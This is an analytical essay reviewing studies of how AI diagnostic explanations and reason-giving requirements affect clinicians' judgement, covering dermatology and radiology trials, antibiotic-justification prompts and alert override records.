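ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, put the "AI diagnostic dilemma" at the top of its list of safety concerns for 2026. *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026), from the American Hospital Association, relays ECRI's advice that AI should support clinical judgement and not replace it. This advice sets a priority, but a hospital could agree with it without changing how anyone works.

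Chris Longhurst, an executive at UC San Diego Health, told Rosenbluth that the health system had invested in simulation training, which doctors could use to practise procedures without AI. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. No hospital appears to have published figures on how its clinicians perform without AI before and after such a programme, so a manager choosing between simulators, unaided sessions and a reserve has little evidence beyond estimates like those above.

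## What machine explanations do to clinicians' judgement

Developers hope that machine explanations will keep clinicians thinking, which would reduce a hospital's need for simulators and unaided sessions. If a radiologist can see why the software suspects cancer, she can check its reasons against the scan, then accept the good answers and reject the bad ones. The physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey wanted explanations, and so did about half of the clinicians Ipsos questioned in 2026.

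To find out whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to look at the two separately. Suppose clinicians follow right advice in 80% of cases and wrong advice in 40%. If an explanation changes those figures to 90% and 20%, it has helped. If it changes them to 90% and 60%, it has only made the advice more persuasive, although average accuracy will still rise if the machine is right often enough.

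### Skin photographs

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI system's advice. They asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They asked 153 primary care physicians to do a harder task, which was to name the skin disease in a photograph, giving up to three answers. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

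Each person judged 12 photographs. The AI was wrong about two of them in the lay group and about two or three in the physicians' group. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and level of confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short rationale written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Some gave their own answer first and revised it after seeing the AI's. The rest saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered with it hidden.

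With AI, the lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the gain from correct advice and the loss from incorrect advice, with written rationales having the largest effect. Lay people became more willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging when to follow it. When the AI was right, they trusted written rationales more than heat maps or similar images, especially where three dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

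On average, the rationale still helped. Compared with the diagnosis alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held at other levels of AI accuracy, lay people would do better with the rationale whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who measured only average accuracy would therefore choose the most persuasive format and miss that it did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

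Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%.

| What physicians saw | Gain, first diagnosis | Gain, any of three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), reports that clinicians did best with the bare prediction. This was true for the first diagnosis, but the difference between the bare prediction and the written rationale could be due to chance. The rationale's effect was 8.1 points smaller (95% confidence interval: 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 larger). When any of the three diagnoses counted, physicians with heat maps gained most.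 Physicians with written rationales gained least on both measures, which doesn't support the idea that physicians need reasons to benefit from advice.

### Were the physicians resilient?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and catches a bad explanation by checking the AI against her training.

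That may be true, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The physicians were right in only about one case in nine, so bad advice could rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the AI misled a physician into replacing her own wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, her score stayed the same. The lay people were right about 70% of the time, so bad advice could lower their scores much more.

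The physicians also did not use much of the AI's good advice. Copying its answer every time would have made them right in about 79% of cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right in only about 33%. They may have been wary of the AI in general, which would protect them from wrong advice even if they could not recognise it.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that they relied on the AI more than the physicians did. One of their measures was the share of "deferential" participants, those who got none of the photographs right when the AI was wrong. The task is so hard that a person can meet that definition without deferring at all. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting every one of those two or three photographs wrong. Students who know less dermatology would meet the definition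 more often, even if they relied on the AI no more than physicians did.

The best result for written rationales was a stronger correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, at 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This held even when the AI was wrong. The correlation appears to compare physicians with one another. If so, it shows that the more accurate physicians were more confident, but not that any of them could tell which of their own answers were doubtful. That ability could be valuable, because a doctor who recognizes a doubtful answer can ask a colleague.

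The order of the answers made no measurable difference to final accuracy. Physicians who gave their own answer first finished 2.0 points below those who saw the AI's first, with an interval from 9.1 points below to 5.0 above. When a written rationale came first, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the physicians were split evenly, each combination of format and order had only about 19 of them, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from the department where Xu works, presents the order effect as an established finding, although the evidence for it is only suggestive.

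### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Written reasons did better in a trial with radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had one or two scans and about 55 words on the patient, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked alone. Each of the other groups saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a single answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

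| Format | Model right | Radiologists' gain over no support (95% interval) | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Where the table gives a range of answers followed, the two figures are for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

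Radiologists given step-by-step rationales gained the most, and were 7.2 points more accurate than those given single answers. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. But the table shows that radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with a rationale as with a single answer, so only the comparison with lists supports this explanation.

A simpler explanation is that the advice was better. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when the researchers asked it to explain its reasoning step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a single answer. When it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was right in 13 cases. One extra right answer in 20 could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to five percentage points, which could account for much of the 7.2 points.

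Spitzer and colleagues tested in two ways whether better advice from the model explained the step-by-step group's advantage. In a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two groups with support. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the model had been equally right or equally wrong in every format. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of these cases with step-by-step rationales, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with single answers and 77.6% without support. The researchers fairly point out that this restriction removed the cases where support made the most difference. It therefore remains unclear whether the rationales helped radiologists judge the advice or only came with better advice.

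The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to the explanations. In the step-by-step group, they followed correct diagnoses in 91% of cases when the explanation was correct and in 94% when it contained errors. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and skimmed the rest, much as the clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study did with a language model's output.

The lists led radiologists into the most errors. They also gave reasons and, at about 209 words, were slightly longer than the step-by-step rationales, so a lack of explanation was not the problem. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth diagnosis. The ranking may have mattered more. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, but radiologists still mostly chose the first.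 In Kourtidis and colleagues' experiment, family doctors who saw about 20 diagnoses in alphabetical order changed their minds hardly more often than doctors without a list.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales would have scored 80% by accepting every answer. They followed about 92% of its right answers and rejected 70% of its wrong ones, so they would have scored about 88% if they had corrected every wrong answer they rejected. They scored below 80%, so more than half of their replacements for those wrong answers must also have been wrong. An explanation may help clinicians see that an answer is wrong, but they still have to find the right one themselves.

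### Earlier experiments

Before language models, researchers mostly tested heat maps and lists of the patient features behind a prediction. A heat map could in principle expose a faulty model by highlighting a part of the image unrelated to the disease. In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased models and showed clinicians image explanations of their output. The explanations did little to protect them from the bad advice.

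*Explaining decisions without explainability?* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024) summarises three other experiments. Jacobs and colleagues found that wrong recommendations worsened clinicians' choice of antidepressants, most of all when the system listed the patient features supposedly behind them. Tschandl and colleagues found that wrong advice on skin cancer made clinicians at every level of experience do worse than without the tool. Gaube and colleagues found that some clinicians accepted every wrong recommendation while others rejected every one. An average would hide this split, which suggests that some people decide how far to trust a system before they look at the case.

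Research on melanoma gives more encouraging results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that marks regions of an image and gives reasons in words. Dermatologists trusted it more than the same kind of AI without explanations, and were more confident in their diagnoses. Xu and colleagues note that this study, like theirs, found no significant difference in accuracy between formats. Greater trust without greater accuracy is not obviously an improvement. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports better accuracy.

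### Why the results differ

The two recent experiments may disagree less than they seem to, since a benefit of two or three points would fit both. Each compared a written rationale with a bare or nearly bare answer. Xu and colleagues' interval for physicians runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the rationale, and Spitzer and colleagues' interval for radiologists runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points better.

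If the difference is real, the radiologists' expertise may explain it. They averaged 13.6 years in medicine and were working in their own specialty, whereas the physicians averaged six years in practice and were judging rashes. To use a rationale, a reader has to know whether it describes the image correctly and how strongly it supports the diagnosis. Lay people could do little of either, and written rationales misled them more than any other group.

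The rationales also differed in what readers could check. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to be as brief as possible, and it described a photograph that the physician could already see. The radiologists' rationales connected the scan with the patient's history and symptoms. A rationale can help even an expert when it brings together findings that a busy reader might not have connected, but mostly takes up her time when it repeats what is in front of her.

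The lay people had to choose between melanoma and a mole, so rejecting a wrong answer meant giving the right one. Physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had hundreds of skin diseases to choose from. A study with two options will therefore tend to show larger effects, both good and bad, than a study where people type in a diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues' study is the better test of explanations themselves, because they showed the same model's predictions in every format. Spitzer and colleagues changed the explanation and the quality of the advice together. This is closer to what happens when a hospital changes its prompts, but it makes the cause of any benefit harder to identify. Both teams used versions of GPT-4 that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may come with better arguments.

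Good evidence shows that explanations make people with little expertise more willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. There is no convincing evidence so far that explanations help clinicians tell the difference.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an image classifier made the diagnosis and a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote the rationale. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label and instructed it to explain the reason for the diagnosis, whether the label was right or wrong. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so its rationales could accurately describe how the classifier chose the label only by coincidence.

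GPT-4V's rationales were plausible even when the classifier was wrong. In one case the classifier had labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues say that the rationales rarely described signs that were absent. More often they cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. Such errors are hard to catch, because a reader who looks for asymmetry in the mole will find some.

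A language model that makes the diagnosis itself can also give reasons that did not lead to it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the diagnosis, although it might have given the same diagnosis whatever it wrote. In the step-by-step example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the model gives the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, in the first sentence and the supporting findings afterwards, so the written reasons cannot have led it to that diagnosis.

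The diagnosis in that example was right, but one of the reasons given for it was poor. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", the model's rationale lists the surgical removal of the eye, which was done partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. The case description gives no result from the tissue, so nothing had been confirmed. A radiologist could see this by comparing the rationale with the description, but not just by noticing that the argument was well organised.

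A researcher can test whether a model's rationale is faithful in much the same way as the Plymouth group tested family doctors. If the model cites a patient's fever as a reason for its diagnosis, the researcher can remove the fever from the case and see whether the diagnosis changes or becomes less certain. If it never does, the model did not use the fever as a reason. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, and that such explanations do little to help verify how it reasoned.

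Heat maps have a similar weakness. McCradden and Stedman explain that a heat map can highlight irrelevant areas as well as relevant ones, and can look the same for patients with very different conditions. People find it convincing when it highlights the area they would have looked at, and assume the model reasoned as they did.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the clinician wants to know. Suppose a model has learned that patients with a chest drainage tube usually have a collapsed lung, because doctors treat a collapsed lung with one. It labels an X-ray "collapsed lung" because of the tube, but its written rationale mentions a dark area with no lung markings. The doctor looks, sees the dark area and agrees. Her justification is sound, and it does not matter to this patient that the model used the tube.

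The unfaithful rationale matters for the next patient, who has a collapsed lung but no tube yet. The doctor now believes that the model recognises the dark area, so it may reassure her when it labels this X-ray "normal". Although the rationale gave her a good reason to agree with the model about the first patient, it left her with a false belief about how the model works. A clinician who defers to a model needs accurate beliefs about it, and a rationale written to support the model's answer is a poor source of them. She would learn more from the model's results on patients without tubes.

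### Borrowed reasons

A clinician who adopts a machine's rationale can immediately name the supporting findings, but that meets only part of the earlier definition of being able to say why she agrees.

The rationale for the irregular mole gave a relevant but insufficient reason for the diagnosis. A family doctor who reads it might say "it's melanoma, because the two halves don't match". Asymmetry makes melanoma more likely, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. The rationale did not compare the two possibilities, because the researchers had asked GPT-4V only to support the label. Unless the doctor can make that comparison herself, she cannot say how strongly the asymmetry supports a diagnosis of melanoma.

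A clinician should be careful about counting a model's rationale as extra evidence. If the model writes equally convincing rationales for right and wrong answers, then by Bayes' rule a convincing rationale doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Only the parts she can check against the patient can change the odds. Xu told Columbia DBMI that people with less experience may treat the explanation as evidence in its own right. They would then be counting the machine's opinion twice, as the answer and as evidence for it.

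Doctors also get nearly all their reasons from other people, and nobody thinks less of their judgement for it. A radiologist, for example, learned from a teacher that irregular margins suggest cancer. But her teacher gave her a general rule, which she learned to apply by looking at many scans and getting some of them wrong. The machine's rationale has already applied the rule to this patient, so she can skip that work. A good teacher also wouldn't argue just as readily for the opposite diagnosis if given it, whereas GPT-4V produced a rationale for whichever label it received.

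Researchers could test whether clinicians' reasons are their own by having a language model write two rationales for the same photograph, one for melanoma and one for a harmless mole, and showing each clinician only one. If clinicians accept whichever diagnosis they see and give the matching reasons, they are repeating what they read. If most give the same diagnosis whichever rationale they see, and those shown the opposing rationale can explain what is wrong with it, the reasons are their own even when they use the machine's words.

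A clinician can learn from a machine's rationale why its answer is right, but only if she knows enough to have rejected a bad rationale. A specialist who had overlooked a mole's asymmetry may see why it matters as soon as she reads about it, and could explain it to a student the next day. A first-year resident might repeat the same explanation without knowing what a harmless asymmetrical mole looks like.

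The difference affects anyone who later relies on the medical record. Suppose the resident pastes the machine's rationale into her note, and the model generated that rationale after it had produced the diagnosis. The note is then a rationalisation, because neither she nor the machine used those reasons to reach the diagnosis. A colleague can still check the reasons against the patient, but he will probably assume that a doctor weighed the findings and considered the alternatives. He may therefore check less carefully than if the note read "the software suggested melanoma and I agreed".

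How often clinicians adopt a machine's reasons in this way is unknown, because neither Xu's team nor Spitzer's asked participants to explain their diagnoses. The radiologists, who followed right answers whether or not the explanation was correct, may have relied on their own reasons and ignored the machine's. Clinicians are more likely to adopt the machine's reasons when they have none of their own, as with students or experienced doctors working outside their field. Over several months, a family doctor who reads a rationale for every rash might learn some dermatology, or might stop describing rashes to herself before reading. An experiment with 12 photographs is too short to show which of these happens.

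## Requiring clinicians to state their own reasons

A reason-giving requirement is a rule or design that makes clinicians state their own reasons, whether or not the machine also gives some. For example, a family doctor who must describe a rash before the software shows her its diagnosis has to keep describing rashes herself. Hospitals have used such requirements for decades, mostly to discourage particular prescriptions and tests, so researchers know much more about what reasons clinicians enter than about whether entering them helps maintain their judgement.

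### Three designs

In a commit-first design, a radiologist opens a chest scan with the software's marks hidden. She records her reading, perhaps with the finding that most influenced it and how sure she is. The system locks her entry and then shows the machine's answer, and she can keep her reading or change it. Because the record holds her first and final readings, a colleague can later see whether she reached the machine's answer before seeing it.

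In other systems, the clinician sees the advice or warning, decides what to do, and has to type a reason before the system accepts the decision. The reason usually goes into the patient's record, where colleagues can read it. It may have come from the patient's findings, from habit or from the machine.

A system can also challenge the clinician by presenting an argument for a rival diagnosis. She might read an argument for pneumonia beside one for a clot in the lung and have to decide which diagnosis fits the patient better. If she must also name the finding that counts against the rival, she has to compare the two diagnoses, which is part of being able to say why she agrees with the system.

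### Answering before the machine does

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to cut the carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

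These participants were not experts, and clinicians may behave differently. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, answering first made no measurable difference to physicians' accuracy. Second opinions often fail to influence experts, and Sivaraman and colleagues suggest this may be because experts under time pressure recognise a pattern and settle on a plan before the recommendation arrives.

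Committing to an answer first could help clinicians keep a correct answer when the machine is wrong, but it can also lead them to keep a wrong one. The radiologist in the earlier example would get 800 of 1,000 cases right alone and 900 by always deferring to the software. If she kept her first answer in a random half of their disagreements, she would get 850. A hospital that makes clinicians commit first therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, such as Kempt and Nagel's second physician.

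Clinicians can also bypass the design. A radiologist in a hurry can enter "normal" for every scan to see the machine's answer, then change her entry. The hospital could spot this from first answers that take two seconds and are rarely kept. Someone who looks briefly and guesses would be harder to spot.

### Justifying an antibiotic

The best evidence that requiring reasons changes what clinicians do comes from a trial without a diagnostic machine. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months. One intervention was a prompt that asked clinicians to type a justification when they ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that antibiotics don't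 help, such as a cold. Other people could read the justification in the patient's record. If clinicians left the box empty, the record showed that they had given no justification. If they cancelled the order, they didn't need to type anything.

Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with the prompt. In practices with none of the interventions, where clinicians had only taken a short course on the guidelines, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. Meeker and colleagues estimated the prompt's effect at 7.0 percentage points, so more than half of the fall would have happened without it. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% over a year, but the researchers found no significant link between the fall and any of the interventions. Clinicians may prescribe more carefully when they know researchers are tracking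 their prescriptions.

The effect of the prompt did not last. Linder, Meeker and colleagues followed the practices for 12 months after the interventions stopped (*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, 2017). Among clinicians who had to justify antibiotics during the intervention, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control practices it fell from 14.2% to 11.8% (Infection Control Today, *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, 2017). This left no significant difference between the two groups. Clinicians who had instead received comparisons with their peers still prescribed less than the controls.

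Once the prompt was removed, clinicians drifted back toward their old prescribing habits, much as the Leeds doctors' accuracy fell when the computer feedback stopped. If writing justifications had taught clinicians something, the benefit should have lasted. They probably already knew that antibiotics don't cure colds, and the prompt made prescribing them slower and more embarrassing.

### Fewer tests or better notes?

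A larger trial used similar prompts to reduce unnecessary tests. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 practices in and around Chicago, with 371 clinicians. Both groups got a short course, and the intervention group also got alerts when they ordered a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, for a man over 75, or a urine test for a woman of 65 or older without a specific reason. The alerts warned of harms and prompted clinicians for a justification, and the PSA alert also included a note that most colleagues rarely ordered the test.

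After 18 months, annual PSA testing in the group with alerts had fallen by 8.7 tests per 100 patients relative to the control group, and urine testing by 5.5. Almost all of the PSA difference came from a rise of 8.2 tests per 100 in the control group, while testing barely changed in the group with alerts. The alerts may have prevented a rise more than they changed existing habits. An alert about overtreating diabetes that gave warnings without requiring a reason reduced overtreatment by only 1.4 patients per 100. This hints that requiring a reason contributed to the effect of the other alerts, but taking a patient off a drug is also harder than not ordering a test.

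Changes in coding could also explain the urine result. A test counted as unnecessary if the record contained no code for a relevant symptom, so a clinician could improve her figures by ordering fewer tests or by entering "urinary frequency" more often. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that overtesting is hard to distinguish from poor documentation in their data. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), the PSA effect disappeared in the year after the alerts stopped, while the urine effect lasted. Clinicians might well have kept entering codes out of habit, though they may also have learned to order fewer urine tests.

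The same doubt applies to many prompts in electronic records. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a review of 54 randomised trials in primary care, found that prompts made notes more complete and accurate, but the evidence on patients' health was less consistent.

### What clinicians type

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 justifications from 50 clinicians in three pilot studies, one of them for Persell's trial. The justifications averaged 29 characters, about the length of one that read "has tried 4 other therapies". Some clinicians wrote only "anxiety" or "discussed", and versions of "benefits outweigh risk" were common. Three physicians tried to judge from the text whether each decision was appropriate, and rated 65% of the justifications as uncertain.

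A few of the reasons were good. One clinician explained that a man with bone pain had once had a raised PSA result and refused further tests, so his cancer might have spread. A colleague could check that reasoning against the patient's case. The three physicians saw only the text in the box, so a clinician who entered one word there may have given a full argument in the notes.

Clinicians explain themselves even less when they override drug warnings. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six American veterans' hospitals. The system required a reason for overriding the most serious warnings, yet 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons given for those warnings would have helped a pharmacist check the prescription. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive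 assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals.

| What the Saudi clinicians entered | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician Approved Override" | 43.4% |
| No reason selected | 37.7% |
| Another choice from the menu | 18.6% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

The reason clinicians gave most often was only that a physician had overridden the alert. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC". The clinicians had little time to give better reasons, since the system produced more than three alerts for every drug they ordered on the wards.

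Designers are also partly to blame for uninformative answers. *Structured override reasons*, on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of drug interaction alerts at ten sites. Clinicians there could choose from 177 reasons, many of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. More recent menus list what clinicians plan to do next. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. They mostly chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These may be sensible plans, and a hospital could check whether clinicians carried them out, but they don't explain why the advice was wrong for the patient.

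An override with an empty reason can still be appropriate, so typed reasons are a poor measure of clinicians' judgement. Two pharmacists in Alsaidan's study compared 307 overrides with the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. The study sampled rare and common alerts in similar numbers, so this is not the hospitals' overall rate, and the figure for new drug allergies was only 43%. In an American study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings, which AHRQ PSNet (2019) summarises, reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that clinicians had been wrong to override 158 of 496 drug interaction alerts (32%), and that they had typed an explanation for only 18.

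### Agreeing takes one click

Nearly all these systems require a reason only from clinicians who disagree with them. A doctor who cancels an order after a warning doesn't have to explain why, while one who goes ahead has to type a reason or choose one from a menu. Designers sometimes do this on purpose. In *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing*, researchers prepare a referral to a genetic counsellor for each eligible patient. The clinician can sign it from her inbox without opening the patient's visit, but has to give a reason for declining it.

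*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the protocol for a primary care trial, extends the approach to patients whom a model predicts to be at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. Their clinicians must justify starting an opioid, exceeding a set dose, or combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. If the model wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, the prompt does not appear, and the clinician does not have to explain why she relied on its absence.

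Requiring a reason for only one of two choices makes sense when the other is nearly always right. Very few people with a cold need an antibiotic, so a clinician who wants to prescribe one should be able to say why. But a machine's diagnosis may be wrong in one case out of ten, with no sign of which one. Meeker's trial suggests that clinicians choose an option less often when they have to justify it. If a hospital requires a reason only for disagreeing with a machine, its clinicians will probably agree more often, including when the machine is wrong.

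Whether patients would benefit depends on which disagreements clinicians give up. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, the careful clinician overruled the machine 105 times. Suppose having to type a reason makes her accept its answer in 35 of those cases.

| | No reason needed | She drops 35 at random | She drops mostly weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's 100 errors: corrected | 60 | 40 | 55 |
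| Machine's 900 right answers: overturned | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Final answers right | 915 | 910 | 940 |
| Cases where clinician and machine agree | 895 | 930 | 930 |

If she drops disagreements because she is busy, five more patients get a wrong answer. If trying to write a reason makes her notice that she has none, 25 more get a right answer. The agreement rate rises to 93% either way, so a manager could not tell from that figure alone whether the rule had helped. No published trial appears to have compared a diagnostic system that always requires a reason with one that requires a reason only when the clinician disagrees.

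More predictably, the record fills up with reasons for disagreeing. As *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales* points out, designers can read these to find alerts that appear when they shouldn't. But unless the law or the hospital requires a fuller note, a clinician who agrees leaves only a signature. If she and the machine were both wrong, an investigator cannot tell whether she checked the scan, relied on the software's track record or clicked without looking. A second-opinion rule also misses these cases of false confirmation.

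### Being answerable for the result

Recording a reason may change how clinicians behave, whatever the reason says, because colleagues can read it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether being answerable to others reduces automation bias. They gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who did not.

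Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes went wrong. Telling pilots that they would have to account for themselves made no significant difference. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

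Clinicians resemble the pilots more than the students, since they already sign for their decisions and can lose their licence over them, so requiring them to state reasons may add little. Pilots who felt more accountable did check more, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to do both. The student experiment suggests that what people expect to answer for matters. A radiologist whose manager counts the scans she reads per hour will still be accountable for speed if she also has to fill in a box for her reasons.

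### Arguing with a rival diagnosis

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe an experiment with systems that present two diagnoses and a persuasive argument for each. Both arguments come from a single system in one version and from two separate systems in the other. The clinician acts as a judge and, since both arguments sound convincing, has to go back to the patient's findings to choose.

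Fregosi and colleagues published the plan for their study in 2025, while they were still collecting data. Medical students and clinicians in Milan each work through five written cases with ordinary advice, which gives a single diagnosis and an explanation, then five with competing diagnoses. The researchers write all the advice themselves. They record accuracy and confidence, and use 22 statements to measure how far participants feel the decision was their own. They acknowledge that any improvement in the last five cases could come from practice, because everyone does the ordinary ones first.

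The design also has a weakness that more data won't fix. One statement is about whether participants are prepared to defend their decisions to an outside authority, but nobody asks them to defend one. A clinician can feel that a decision was entirely hers and still be unable to name a finding that rules out the rival diagnosis. The researchers could easily test this by having participants write one sentence against the diagnosis they reject.

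Two diagnoses may also be too few. A clinician who has to choose between pneumonia and a clot may not think of heart failure. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses mostly chose the first, even when it was wrong. A hospital could reduce the risk of overlooking a diagnosis by having clinicians commit to their own before the arguments appear, though this would make each case take even longer.

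### Does explaining build skill?

If writing down their reasons builds clinicians' skill, it might be worth the time even when it doesn't change the current decision. The most relevant experiments come from medical education and did not involve AI.

For *The Influence of Medical Students' Self-Explanations on Diagnostic Performance* (2011), Martine Chamberland and colleagues asked 36 third-year medical students to diagnose written cases. Half of the students explained each case aloud to themselves as they worked, without feedback. The two groups did equally well on these cases. A week later, all the students diagnosed new, harder cases. Those who had explained the earlier cases did better, but only on the topic the students knew less well.

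Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt have studied structured reflection, the exercise on which the GPT-4 trial based its grid of findings for and against each diagnosis. In their experiments with doctors in specialist training, reflection improved diagnosis of complex cases but not simple ones. It also helped when doctors had mistaken a case for a similar-looking disease they had recently seen. A machine's suggestion might mislead doctors in much the same way, by bringing one disease to mind. In one study, students who had practised with structured reflection did better a week later than those who had only named a diagnosis.

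These results support asking for reasons from trainees and from experienced clinicians working outside their field. They give little support for asking a chest radiologist to explain her reading of routine nodules. Participants also spent several minutes on a case and produced a full explanation, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of typing a 29-character reason to close a window.

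The participants in these studies worked out the diagnosis themselves, whereas a clinician with a machine's answer on the screen would be explaining that answer. In other subjects, students who explain worked solutions to themselves tend to learn more from them, so clinicians might learn from explaining a machine's correct answers. They might also learn its errors, because arguing for a wrong diagnosis gives them a new reason to believe it.

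### A form for agreeing with a chest scan

Suppose a hospital decides to ask radiologists for reasons when they agree. On a CT scan of a 67-year-old smoker, the software marks a nodule as probable cancer. Before the radiologist can sign, a form asks her for three things:

- the finding that most supports cancer
- the likeliest other explanation
- the finding that counts against it

On the first morning, she writes that the nodule has grown from 6 to 9 mm in a year, and that it might be a scar from an old infection, but such scars rarely grow. A colleague could check the measurements against the two scans. Her note also shows what would change her mind, such as finding that the nodule was already 9 mm last year.

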